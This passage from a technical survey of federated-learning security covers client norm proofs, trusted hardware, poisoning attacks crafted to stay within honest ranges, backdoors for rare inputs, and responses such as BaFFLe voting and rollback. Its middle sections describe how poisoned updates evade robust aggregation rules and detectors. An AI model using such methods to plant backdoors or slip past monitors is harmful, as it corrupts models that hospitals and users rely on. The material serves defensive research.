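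Checking only a random sample of the entries against an L-infinity limit cut the client's time from 154 seconds to 9. The server picks the sample after the client has committed to its update, so the client cannot adjust the update to it. If at least 0.5% of the entries are too large, a sample of about 3,700 will miss them all only once in 100 million attempts. But a sample of that size would find a single oversized entry among 262,000 only 1.4% of the time. *RoFL* argues that an attack through so few entries would have to be extremely sophisticated. Bell and colleagues criticize a similar scheme because changing one or a few entries by a large amount can corrupt a model. Their assumption seems safer, especially since a numerical fault can also produce one enormous entry.

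Bell and colleagues reduce the data sent by using a single 256-bit commitment to the whole update. Proving an L-infinity limit for 262,144 parameters of 16 bits took a laptop about 76 seconds, and their tests on a Pixel 6 Pro phone ran about three times slower. They also repeated the four training tasks from *RoFL*. On the image network with 273,000 parameters, an L2 proof raised the client's computing time per round from 21 to 100 seconds and its data traffic by about 1%. The corresponding RoFL round took an estimated 2,250 seconds, with 36 times the traffic. That estimate covers the whole round on different machines, which makes the comparison of times rough but does not explain the difference in traffic.

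ACORN has two versions. With ACORN-detect, the server can detect misbehaviour but then has to abandon the training round. ACORN-robust also identifies the misbehaving client and removes its contribution. It does this by having pairs of clients commit to their shared mask, so that a mismatch exposes cheating. ACORN-robust needs more rounds of messages as the number of clients grows, though newer protocols need only a fixed number.

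*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that a server which can only abort gives attackers an easy way to stop training. One hospital that sent an invalid update every night would prevent the other nine from finishing a round. In EIFFeL the server removes invalid updates and continues. Each client splits its update and proof into pieces and sends one to every other client, and the clients check the proof together under the server's supervision. An error-correcting code tolerates false answers as long as fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. When 10 of 100 clients sent poisoned updates, a digit classifier reached the same accuracy as without poisoning, at 2.4 seconds per round. However, the data each client sends grows with the square of the number of clients.

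The proofs take far fewer resources with a second server. In *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023), each client splits its update into two random-looking parts, one for each server. An update of 198 might become 730 and 468, which add up to 1,198 and wrap to 198. Each server adds up the parts it holds, and the two totals together give the sum of the updates. To check for wrapping in the squares, PINE multiplies the entries by random values of −1, 0 or 1 and adds up the results. The total will probably be small if the update is small and large if the squares have wrapped, and several repetitions make an error very unlikely. PINE adds 22% more data for 10,000 parameters and 0.49% for a million, while the older Prio3 method adds at least 1,500%. PINE also enforces the length limit exactly, whereas an earlier lightweight protocol could accept updates 50 times longer than the limit.

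The table compares the data per client for 262,144 parameters and 1,000 clients. An unprotected update would take 0.7 MB. The first four figures come from Bell and colleagues, who assume an L-infinity limit and at most 5% malicious clients. They extrapolated the figure for EIFFeL, a competing system. The last figure follows from PINE's 64-bit entries.

| System | What the client proves | Updates stay private if | After an invalid update | Data per client |
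|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | L2 or L-infinity limit | Few enough clients collude with the server | Server drops the client, but false masks end the round | Over 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | Any public check on one update | Under about a third of clients collude with the server | Server drops the update | About 240 GB |
| ACORN-detect | L2 or L-infinity limit | Few enough clients collude with the server | Round ends | 1.0 MB |
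| ACORN-robust | L2 or L-infinity limit | The server also follows the protocol | Server drops the client | 1.4 MB |
| PINE | L2 limit | The two servers do not collude | Servers drop the update | About 2.1 MB |

ACORN-robust's figure rises to 14 MB if up to a third of the clients may be malicious, and Bell and colleagues did not time this version. EIFFeL's quadratic growth is much less of a problem with ten hospitals, and being able to continue without the offender may justify the extra data.

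### Standards and deployment

PINE appears to have the lowest overhead, but it needs two organisations that clients trust not to collude, and these are difficult to find. *RoFL* reports, based on conversations with companies, that they had struggled to set this up even with an outside non-profit as the second party.

Standards for the two-server approach are at an advanced stage. Barnes, Cook and colleagues (2026) have specified a family of protocols in which the servers can detect invalid values, and no server sees an individual value as long as one server is honest. They wrote the specification for the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), which works alongside the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets technical standards for the internet. The review record for the specification, the IRTF's *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (2026), shows a ballot that opened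 on 18 October 2026, with no objection in the three votes recorded by 29 October. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, by Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026), specifies the companion protocol for exchanging the messages and was still with its IETF working group that month.

These documents suit the collection of statistics better than the training of large models. PINE was developed because Prio3, the general-purpose method in the IRTF specification, has high overhead for long vectors. *Private Inexpensive Norm Enforcement (PINE) VDAF* (Chen and Patton, 2024) proposed adding PINE specifically for federated learning, but the draft was last revised in February 2025 and has expired. Research on validated sums continues, for example in *SCIF* (Su, Bangalore and colleagues, 2025), which also concerns the collection of statistics.

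Bell and colleagues say that predictive typing already uses plain secure aggregation at large scale, and Rothblum and colleagues mention practical uses of Prio. Documented cases of a federated-learning service that requires norm proofs from its clients are hard to find.

### What a valid proof establishes

A valid norm proof shows that the update the client added to the sum has a norm within the limit. It doesn't show that the client trained on anything, that its data are real or correctly labelled, or that the update moves the model in a useful direction.

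Suppose the limit is 2. The hospital with the rare disease has an honest update of +12. It cannot produce a valid proof for that update, so it clips the update to +2 and proves that the clipped value is within the limit. An attacker who wants the model to overestimate stays also sends +2. Both proofs are valid, and the server cannot tell the two clients apart.

The proof does remove the advantage of rewriting an update directly. In *RoFL*'s tests, once a norm limit applied, model poisoning did little better than following the protocol with poisoned data. If updates are weighted by each client's number of examples, though, the proof must cover the weighted update, or clients must also prove that the number they report is within a limit.

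Clients can prove more than the size of their updates. EIFFeL lets the server require any check that uses only additions and multiplications on a single update and public numbers. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) has clients prove that their model is close to a reference model in both distance and cosine similarity. The server trains the reference on clean data, so the method has the same blind spots as FLTrust, and its cosine check, like CustodianFL's, detects only large changes. The main weakness is that the server has to give every client the reference and both thresholds, so an attacker can privately test a poisoned model against them and adjust it until it passes.

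### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. The processor signs a statement identifying the program running there. Clients check this statement and then encrypt their updates so that only that program can decrypt them. The program can compare individual updates using FLAME, FLTrust or any other detector, and it releases only the combined model.

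This avoids most of the overhead of proofs, and the checks no longer have to be public or limited to single updates. But clients must trust the manufacturer, the program and the hardware's resistance to attack. That resistance failed in 2018, when researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract secret keys from Intel's protected environment. The detector's output can also leak information. If the program reports the hospital with the rare disease as an outlier, the operators learn something about its patients.

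Protected hardware on each client could instead certify that the client ran the original training software. That would stop a model poisoner from writing an update directly, but the software would still train on any data an attacker supplied.

### Checking only the combined model

The server sees the combined update and the new global model anyway, so checking them requires no extra access to clients' data. In the ten-hospital attack, the updates add up to 200, but the sum of ten honest updates between −1 and +1 cannot exceed 10. The server can therefore flag the round without seeing any single update. This works less well for large groups. If 1,000 phones send honest updates in the same range, a sum of 200 may just mean that many of the updates point in the same direction.

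The server can also test the new model on trusted data, or ask clients to test it on theirs, as BaFFLe does. With a server-side test, operators don't have to trust special hardware or a second server, but they have to trust that the test data would reveal the damage. Test data usually would not reveal a backdoor with a rare trigger.

A check on the combined model cannot show which phone sent a poisoned update, so the server can only accept or reject the whole round. If 1,000 phones were split into ten groups of 100, each with its own secure sum, the server could trace a flag to one group and keep the updates from the other nine. But each phone's update would then be hidden among 100 instead of 1,000.

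## Poisoned updates that stay within the limits

Checks on an update's size, its distance from other updates and the client's history all rely on the second premise, that harmful updates fall outside the range of honest updates. Since 2019, researchers have designed attacks to break this premise. The attackers send many small updates, from several clients or over many rounds, instead of a single large one that would replace the model. Each small update could have come from an honest client.

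### How small shifts add up

Suppose six of ten hospitals are honest and send −0.7, −0.4, −0.1, +0.1, +0.3 and +0.4, which average −0.07. The other four collude to make the model overestimate stays, and each sends +0.4, the same as the highest honest update. Any limit that accepts every honest update also accepts theirs. The table compares a plain average with three robust rules, each set to withstand four attackers.

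| Rule | Change to the model | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | +0.12 | 0.19 |
| Median | +0.35 | 0.42 |
| Trimmed mean | +0.35 | 0.42 |
| Krum | +0.40 | 0.47 |

All three robust rules give results further from the honest average than the plain average does. The plain average dilutes the four hostile updates with six honest ones. The median and the trimmed mean estimate the middle of the group, and four identical updates at one edge shift that estimate towards them. Krum selects an update with close neighbours, and the attackers' updates are each other's closest neighbours. A size limit of the median plus three scaled MADs does even worse. Six of the ten updates now have a size of 0.4, so the MAD is zero and the limit is 0.4. The server therefore flags the honest hospital that sent −0.7 and none of the attackers.

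The attackers can do this in every round, adjusting their updates as the honest range moves. The honest hospitals' updates counteract this, because each extra day in the prediction lowers them by half a day. Under the median, the two effects cancel out when the prediction is 0.83 days too high, and further training doesn't reduce the error. Under the plain average, they cancel out when it is 0.37 days too high.

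### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, turned this idea into an attack on whole neural networks. They assumed that the honest values for each parameter follow a normal distribution, and calculated how many standard deviations the attackers can move from the average and still pass as part of the majority. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, a majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest clients whose values lie even further out than their own. Baruch and colleagues calculated the shift from 2 clients out of 50 and got 1.75 standard deviations. But only 26 of the clients are honest, so the fraction should be 2 out of 26, which gives about 1.43.

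If the data is IID, the attackers can get a fair estimate of the average and spread of the updates from the clients they control, without seeing the other clients' updates.

Shifts of this size matter because they affect every parameter at once. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every parameter of every client by half a standard deviation in each round, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.6% to 28.4%. In a more realistic test, attackers controlled about 20% of 51 clients and shifted those clients' parameters by one standard deviation, with losses measured against the accuracy without an attack.

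| Rule | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

As with the hospitals, the plain average did best. Bulyan, which El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed in 2018, selects updates by running Krum repeatedly and then takes a trimmed mean of the selection. It is designed to tolerate attackers on almost a quarter of the clients. But if 12 of 51 clients are hostile, it selects only 27 updates, and the attackers can supply 44% of them. Krum keeps a single update, so it lost a third of its accuracy when attackers controlled only 5% of the clients.

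Baruch and colleagues also planted a backdoor, triggered by a bright square in the corner of an image, using 24% of the clients and shifts of only 0.2 standard deviations. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of triggered images under the three robust rules and on 7% under the plain average. Ordinary accuracy under the robust rules fell from 59.6% to between 52% and 56%, which an operator training a new model might not find suspicious. The plain average is still unsafe, because a single client that ignores the limits can control it, and in another experiment with larger shifts, the backdoor worked every time under the plain average too.

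### Attacks that search for the most harmful update

In 2020, Fang and colleagues treated choosing poisoned updates as an optimisation problem. Their attacker looks for the updates that move the combined result as far as possible from the result without an attack, given the server's rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr simplified the search in 2021. Their attacker starts from that attack-free result, fixes a harmful direction, and looks for the step in that direction that does the most damage.

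Two versions of the later attack, Min-Max and Min-Sum, work without knowledge of the server's rule. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how they avoid checks based on distance. Min-Sum limits the sum of the poisoned update's distances to all the honest updates. Min-Max limits its distance to any honest update to the largest distance between two honest updates. The six honest hospitals' updates range from −0.7 to +0.4, so that limit is 1.1 and the highest update Min-Max allows is +0.4, which is what the four attackers sent.

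In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) compared these attacks on five datasets. They simulated 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, a sixth of the total. They also gave the earlier attacks an unrealistic advantage by letting them see every honest update. The results varied widely. Under the trimmed mean, the attack by Fang and colleagues raised the error rate from 8% to 70% on customer purchases, but only from 2% to 6% on handwritten digits.

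The attack from *A Little Is Enough* had almost no effect in this comparison. With the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, the error rate rose from 34.7% to 35.2%. The size of the shift may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. Baruch and colleagues' formula limits the shift to about 0.4 standard deviations when a sixth of the clients are hostile. The limit would have been about 0.5 in their own CIFAR-10 test, but they used a shift of 1.

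### Pushing the same way in every round

Xie and colleagues found that the earlier attacks often fade partly because they keep changing direction. Each round's poisoned updates push hard in whichever direction does the most damage at that moment. In a test against the trimmed mean, the attack by Fang and colleagues at first reversed its push on only about 10% of the model's parameters from one round to the next, and the model's error rate was high. Later it reversed its push on more than 40%, so successive updates largely cancelled out and the model recovered.

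In their own attack, PoisonedFL, the attackers choose at random before training whether to push each parameter up or down, and every fake client follows that choice in every round. Pushing a parameter by 0.1 a round in the same direction moves it by 10 in 100 rounds, while choosing the direction at random each round would typically leave it only about 1 from where it started. The attackers match the size of their updates to recent changes in the global model, which every client receives, and shrink them if earlier pushes seem to have had no effect. They need no information about honest clients or the server's defence.

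The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error rate of 90%.

| Defence | No attack | Fang and colleagues | Min-Max | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 34.8% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 90.0% |
| Median | 34.5% | 52.0% | 54.6% | 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7% | 50.0% | 49.0% | 90.0% |
| Norm limit | 35.0% | 58.0% | 62.9% | 90.0% |
| FLTrust | 34.8% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 88.8% |
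| FLAME | 37.5% | 37.9% | 37.3% | 80.1% |
| FLDetector | 34.5% | 34.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

A norm limit shrinks each malicious update but doesn't change its direction, so updates that point the same way still add up over time. FLDetector looks for clients whose behaviour changes, but these malicious clients behave consistently. In tests on five datasets with nine ways of combining updates, PoisonedFL made the model about as bad as random guessing, or worse, in 29 of 45 cases.

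The attack's success depends on the number of fake clients. When there were only 5% as many fake clients as honest ones, Multi-Krum and FLAME withstood the attack on CIFAR-10, but the other defences still failed. Even 5% is far above the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for compromised phones. Xie and colleagues reply that fake clients are much cheaper than compromised phones, because an attacker can simulate many phones on one laptop. That argument applies to apps with open registration but hardly to hospitals that join by contract.

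PoisonedFL also disguises only individual updates. An operator can easily notice when a model gets 90% of its answers wrong, even with a small test set. Xie and colleagues expect the operator to abandon such a model, which would amount to a denial of service.

The researchers also tried to detect their own attack. Their detector counted how often the signs in each client's updates changed, which requires a server that can track clients over time. The fake clients' signs never changed, so the detector worked well until the attackers began reversing about 8% of the signs, chosen at random, in each round. Detection then fell to zero, and the attack still ruined the model.

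Attackers may not have to coordinate. In *XFED*, the compromised clients share a goal but don't communicate, see other clients' updates or know the defence. The paper reports that they got past eight defences on six datasets. In the *PoiCGAN* (2026) experiments, by contrast, almost all the older targeted attacks failed when Krum, FLAME or a defence called RLR was added, with average success rates between 16% and 30%. But the paper's own attack, which alters both the features and the labels of training examples, still succeeded 56.5% of the time against FLAME. In all three studies, the strongest attack was the one the paper introduced.

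Defenders have responded by looking for other signs of poisoning. *Compression Footprints* examines the traces compression leaves in an update, and *EnCAgg* (2026) clusters updates to counter poisoning that changes during training. Xie and colleagues' experience with their own detector suggests that such methods need testing against attackers who know about them.

### Backdoors for rare inputs

The backdoors in *Attack of the Tails* respond to natural but rare inputs, which the paper calls edge cases. Its attackers taught an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and a digit classifier to label 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. A third backdoor made a text classifier label positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. The paper defines an edge-case set as one whose inputs each have a probability of at most some small p. The definition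 excludes inputs with zero probability, because a server can more easily recognise those as foreign.

In the weaker form of the attack, clients train normally on poisoned data. Norm clipping slowed this attack but did not stop it, while Krum and Multi-Krum blocked it on CIFAR-10. In the stronger form, the attacker also controls the training and keeps its model within a chosen distance of the global model. When the attacker tuned that distance carefully, the attack got past every defence in the study. Krum sometimes helped the attack by choosing the poisoned update and discarding all the honest ones. The paper does not claim that the attack would defeat every possible defence.

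The attack works best when no honest client has similar inputs. When honest clients held half of the rare images, correctly labeled, the backdoor was weaker but still fairly effective.

The defence also harmed those honest clients. In one test, ten of them had correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected any of their updates. In another, a single honest client had 588 extra photographs of planes from WOW, a different airline, which put it in the same position as the hospital with the rare disease. Krum kept out the backdoor but also rejected that client, and the finished model was poor at recognising WOW planes.

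### Is finding a backdoor computationally hard?

*Attack of the Tails* also offers three mathematical arguments that backdoors are hard to prevent or detect. The first concerns the size of the change that a backdoor needs. Researchers have long known that tiny, well-chosen changes to an input can make a network misclassify it. The paper proves that if such changes exist, an attacker can get the same wrong answers on the original inputs by changing one layer of the network instead. The change to that layer is no larger than

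ε √k / ρ,

where ε is the size of the input changes, k is the number of backdoor inputs, and ρ measures how distinct the layer's responses to different examples are. A backdoor can therefore require only a small update. The proof covers fully connected networks and needs a layer with at least as many units as there are examples, ordinary and backdoor together. Many practical networks don't have one.

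The second argument, about computing time, assumes that the defender has the finished network f and a function g that gives the correct answer for every input. A backdoor is any input on which f and g differ. The paper shows how to translate a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into the question of whether a backdoor exists, so that f and g differ somewhere exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method that could always tell whether f and g differ would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. 3-SAT is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

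This result concerns only the hardest cases, and the networks that attackers actually produce may be much easier to check. It also requires certainty over all possible inputs, whereas a defender might accept a method that finds most backdoors. The definition counts every error as a backdoor, so even an unpoisoned network with 99% accuracy has one. Finally, the proof is about inspecting a finished model, so it doesn't establish whether a server can recognise poisoned updates during training.

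The third argument is that a backdoor can occupy such a small part of the input space that gradient-based searches will almost certainly miss it. The example in the main text doesn't quite work. Its backdoor region is all inputs whose values, each between 0 and 1, average at least one half, which is half of all inputs under the uniform distribution the paper assumes. Raising the cut-off to three quarters fixes this, because with 100 input values, at most about four inputs in a million would then lie in the region. Real photographs are not uniformly distributed, so the argument again shows that hidden backdoors can exist, but not how often a search would fail in practice.

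### Hiding in the normal variation of accuracy

A server that can't recognise a poisoned update can still watch the global model's accuracy, but accuracy also varies when nobody is attacking. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor whose effect on accuracy stays within this variation. They simulated four agencies that jointly train a model to spot crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One agency relabels incidents filmed in poor light as normal so that the shared model will miss such incidents. It confines its poisoned updates to parameters that honest clients rarely change, so later training is less likely to overwrite them.

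Without attacks, accuracy varied by 2% to 3% from round to round, so Kaur and colleagues counted an attack as stealthy if it lowered average accuracy by less than 5%. They compared an agency that attacks continuously with one that attacks occasionally. FedProx is a variant of federated averaging that discourages clients from moving far from the global model.

| Attack | Combining rule | Fall in accuracy | Dark incidents missed at the peak |
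|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | Federated averaging | 1.66% | 56.7% |
| Occasional | FedProx | 1.03% | 54.2% |
| Continuous | Federated averaging | 7.51% | 77.1% |
| Continuous | FedProx | 4.23% | 72.6% |

The server's test set had 380 videos, so a fall of 1.66% is about six extra mistakes. An operator who looks at one round at a time would probably not notice this, but averaging over many rounds might reveal it, because averaging reduces random variation but not a lasting fall. The researchers chose the 5% limit themselves and did not test the attack against any detector of poisoned updates. The compromised agency also had a lot of influence because it held 38% of the training videos.

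It is less clear how long the backdoor lasts. For occasional attacks under federated averaging, Kaur and colleagues report that the model missed over 25% of dark incidents in an average of 336 later rounds, but also that its miss rate fell below 25% for good after an average of 120 rounds. Both can be true only if the second calculation smooths out short-term variation. An unattacked model also misses some incidents in the dark, so some of these misses may be ordinary error.

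### An error that no rule can avoid

Better detectors can't remove the problem entirely. Suppose nine of ten hospitals report that their patients stay 6 days on average, and the tenth reports 30. The server's operator knows that one hospital is dishonest but not which one. Either the tenth hospital is lying, or it is honest and one of the other nine is lying.

- The tenth hospital is lying, and the honest average is 6.
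- The tenth hospital treats a rare disease and is honest, while one of the others is lying. The honest average is then (8 × 6 + 30) / 9 ≈ 8.67.

The server receives the same ten reports in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer in both. The correct answers are 2.67 days apart, so any rule is off by at least 1.33 days in one case. An answer of 7.33 days would make the error equal in both.

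The same argument works for any number of clients. Suppose a share δ of them are hostile, and an equal share report a value that is higher than everyone else's by D. If the high reports are false, the honest average is the lower value. If they are true, it is higher by δD / (1 − δ), and half of that gap is unavoidable. Let s be the standard deviation of the honest values in the second case. The unavoidable error is then

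(s / 2) × √(δ / (1 − 2δ)).

It is proportional to the differences between honest clients, and it also grows with the attackers' share.

| Attackers' share | Unavoidable error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.29 |
| 40% | 0.71 |

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) uses the same ambiguity to prove that, for training in general, the error remains however long training runs and however many gradients the clients compute. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs two training problems that have different best models but for which a robust rule gives the same output, so any training method fails on at least one. According to *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), no meaningful guarantee is possible without a limit on how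 much honest clients differ.

Training can also go wrong under a rule that meets a formal definition of robustness. Such definitions usually allow an error in each round that depends on how far apart the honest updates are. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) gives an example with two honest clients and one parameter. The rule stays within its permitted error in every round, but training ends up minimising a different function from the intended one. Xie and colleagues add that keeping the change in the parameters small does not guarantee a small change in the error rate.

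These bounds describe the worst case, and they depend on honest clients still disagreeing when the model is as good as it can be. If the length-of-stay model had a separate parameter for the rare disease, it could fit every hospital at once. All honest updates would then shrink towards zero as training finished, leaving attackers a much narrower range to hide in. But *Attack of the Tails* found that backdoors were easier to plant in networks with more capacity.

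### What defenders gain by keeping attackers small

Limits still make an attack much weaker, even when the attacker isn't caught. Without a limit, one attacker among ten hospitals could raise the predicted stay by 20 days in a single round. Suppose instead that the attacker has to stay within the honest range, and the other nine hospitals send the updates from the earlier example, between −0.7 and +1.0. If the attacker always matches the highest honest update, the prediction under a plain average settles only 0.16 days too high.

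An attacker who has to keep updates small needs more clients or more time. Model replacement takes one client in one round, while PoisonedFL on CIFAR-10 failed against Multi-Krum and FLAME with 5% fake clients. If attackers control only 0.01% of the phones in a network, the unavoidable error is 1/200 of a standard deviation. A slow attack also gives the operators more rounds to notice something wrong. In a large phone network, where each device will probably take part only once, the attacker constantly needs new devices to continue the attack.

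Defenses work least well against backdoors for rare inputs, because honest clients correct the model only on the kinds of data they have. Suppose the length-of-stay model has a separate parameter for the rare disease, but no honest hospital treats it. Under a plain average with the earlier norm limit of 2, one attacker among ten clients could add 0.2 to that parameter in every round, and no honest update would reverse the change. After 100 rounds, the predicted stay for those patients would be 20 days too long.

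## Alerting, rejecting a round, pausing training and restoring the model

A slow attack gives operators time to notice it, but a flag protects the model only if the server or an operator acts on it. They may also have to undo updates accepted in earlier rounds. In the earlier example, an attacker adds 0.2 days per round to the predicted stay of patients with a rare disease. If a detector flags the attacker after 15 rounds, rejecting the attacker's next update still leaves the prediction 3 days too long.

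### Seven ways to respond

Operators can respond in seven ways, listed here roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Response | What it keeps out of the global model | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | Nothing | Any damage |
| Alert an operator | Nothing until the operator acts | Damage done in the meantime |
| Drop one update | The flagged update | The same client's earlier updates |
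| Reject the round | All of the round's updates, honest ones included | Damage from earlier rounds |
| Pause the job | All updates until the restart | Damage already in the model |
| Roll back | All updates since the saved copy | Poisoning from before that copy |
| Retrain without the culprit | All updates from clients identified as hostile | Updates from attackers nobody has identified |

The value of an alert depends on how quickly somebody reads it. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's system for phones, which trained a word-prediction model for 3,000 rounds in five days, or one round every 2.4 minutes. At that rate, if an alert arrives at midnight and an engineer reads it at eight in the morning, the server has completed another 200 rounds. A group of hospitals that trains one round a night would have completed at most one.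 Training on phones therefore needs an automatic response.

Dropping a single update is the least disruptive response that protects the model by itself, but the server must be able to see individual updates. A single wrong flag does little harm if the client can take part again in the next round. *Method for Detecting Anomalous Local Updates and Isolating Malicious Participants* (Kudrenko, 2026) therefore has the server filter out suspicious updates, count them for each client, and isolate a client only after repeated anomalies. An honest client with unusual data, such as a hospital treating a rare disease, would also be flagged repeatedly, so someone should contact it before the server isolates it.

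Rejecting the whole round is the obvious choice when secure aggregation hides the individual updates, but it also discards the updates from honest phones. If attackers control 0.01% of phones and the server picks 5,000 per round, rejecting every round that contains a compromised phone would waste about 40% of the training to keep out very few poisoned updates.

Pausing training prevents further damage but doesn't repair the model. It also has no effect on copies already in use, which operators have to withdraw separately. This is less of a problem in Google's system, where users don't see a model's predictions while it is still in training. Once training ends, engineers test the model in live experiments.

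A system can combine several responses. *FedTrident* (2026), a scheme for vehicles that jointly learn to classify road conditions, drops suspect updates and then tests the new global model before accepting it. The paper also describes a blacklist for clients and a final step that repairs the damaged model.

### BaFFLe: clients vote on the new model

To reject bad rounds, a server has to evaluate the combined model, often with little data of its own. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has clients evaluate it instead and vote at the end of each round.

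1. The server combines the round's updates into a new model and sends it to ten randomly chosen clients, along with the last ℓ + 1 models it accepted. The number ℓ is called the look-back window.
2. Each of these clients runs all the models on its own data. For every class, it records how many of its examples the model wrongly takes out of that class and how many it wrongly puts in, each as a share of all its examples.
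3. The client calculates how these error rates changed from each model to the next. With ten classes, every step between two models gives 20 numbers.
4. The client compares the newest step with the earlier ones and votes to reject the new model if the step is an outlier.
5. If at least q clients vote to reject, the server discards the new model and keeps the old one.

The voters see only global models, so the method works with secure aggregation. It also uses the voters' data, which an attacker cannot see. An attacker can adjust a backdoored model until it behaves normally on the attacker's own data, but doesn't know how it will behave on the voters' data.

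The outlier test uses the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. Suppose earlier steps typically lie about 1 percentage point from their nearest neighbours, and the newest lies 8 points from its own. Its factor is roughly 8, while a point inside the group has a factor of about 1. With ℓ = 20, a client uses the ten nearest neighbours and votes to reject if the newest step's factor is above the average factor of the last five accepted steps. Ordinary steps will also exceed this average fairly often, so BaFFLe depends on the vote to outweigh individual clients' mistakes.

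### How many votes to require

Suppose n clients vote and n_M of them are hostile. The quorum q, the number of votes needed to reject a model, must satisfy

n_M < q ≤ n − n_M.

The first part stops hostile voters from rejecting a clean model on their own. The second lets honest voters reject a poisoned model without help from the hostile ones. With ten voters, three of them hostile, q can be anything from 4 to 7.

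The formula assumes that honest clients always judge correctly. If one of the seven honest voters is wrong, there can be four wrong votes and six right ones, so q must be 5 or 6. If two are wrong, no quorum works, because there can be as many wrong votes as right ones.

In the tests by Andreina and colleagues, up to five of ten voters failed to recognise a poisoned model. They calculate from this that BaFFLe can tolerate three hostile voters among ten. Their calculation counts the poisoned models that honest voters miss but leaves out their false alarms about clean models.

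### How well BaFFLe works

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with 3,550 clients. A single attacker used model replacement, and no voter had any images that would trigger the backdoor. The table gives results for a quorum of 5 when only clients voted. Its ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the clients and the server.

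| Look-back window | Clean rounds rejected, CIFAR-10 | Poisoned rounds accepted, CIFAR-10 | Clean rounds rejected, FEMNIST | Poisoned rounds accepted, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0–2.1% | 20–60% | 0% | 0–10% |

A window of 20 caught every attack on both datasets, but a window of 10 missed every attack on FEMNIST. Andreina and colleagues chose 20 after seeing these results, so an operator with a different task would have to tune the window again. At a false positive rate of 2.9%, the server throws away about 29 of every 1,000 clean rounds. This rate is a rough estimate because it comes from about four false alarms in five short runs.

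Voting reduces false alarms. When the server judged the CIFAR-10 models alone, with a window of 10 or 20, it wrongly rejected between 11% and 19% of clean rounds. If each of ten voters wrongly rejected 16% of clean rounds, independently of the others, five or more would do so in only 1.3% of clean rounds, which is within the range that Andreina and colleagues observed.

The score on FEMNIST was perfect partly because the attack was easy to detect. It made the model misread an entire class, which per-class error rates should reveal, while the CIFAR-10 attack affected only cars in front of a striped background. Andreina and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method and made sure that the backdoored model classified the attacker's other images correctly. Client voters missed 11% of these attacks with one of the three divisions of the data and none with the other two. The server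 alone missed a third of them with two of the three divisions.

BaFFLe can't start at the beginning of training, when honest updates still change the error rates a lot and would cause false alarms. In one test, it started after about 500 rounds, when two attacks had already happened. The backdoors from those attacks faded by themselves, and BaFFLe caught all but one of the later attacks.

All of these attacks changed the model abruptly. Andreina and colleagues did not test slow attacks that stay within normal variation. Those could be harder to catch, because each accepted model becomes part of the history that voters use to judge the next one.

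The history also takes time to download. Twenty models of 10 MB each come to 200 MB, which compression could reduce to about 20 MB. A hospital that takes part in every round needs only the newest model each time, but a phone that takes part once has to download all twenty.

### False alarms as an attack

Hostile voters can reject clean models as well as approve poisoned ones. The quorum formula prevents them from doing so alone, but they can take advantage of honest voters' mistakes. The table assumes a quorum of 5 and that each honest voter independently wrongly rejects 16% of clean rounds.

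| Hostile voters among ten | Clean rounds rejected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 4.2% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 5 | 100% |

With three hostile voters, which the formula allows, training would take about 45% longer. Raising the quorum to 7 would lower the share of clean rounds that are rejected to 1.5%, but then a poisoned model would be rejected only if all seven honest voters recognised it.

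A single client that only wants to stop training can do so without a vote by sending an update of 198 every time, unless the server drops just that update. Norm proofs that can only end the round have the same weakness.

An automatic pause gives such an attacker even more power, because training stops until somebody investigates. As a compromise, the server could reject individual rounds automatically and pause training only after, say, three rejections in ten rounds. At a false positive rate of 2.9%, chance alone would trigger a pause in about one in 400 sets of ten clean rounds, if false alarms are independent.

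The server should also log who voted to reject, so that an operator could spot a hospital that regularly rejects models the others accept. This doesn't work for phones without lasting identifiers, but an attacker who controls 0.01% of phones will hardly ever have several of them among ten randomly chosen voters.

### When the alarm comes late

A rollback replaces the global model with a checkpoint, a saved copy from an earlier round. Suppose a server saves a checkpoint every five rounds and keeps the latest four. In round 103, an attacker starts adding 0.2 days per round to the prediction for the rare disease. The alarm goes off in round 117, before the server applies that round's updates. The server then has checkpoints from rounds 100, 105, 110 and 115.

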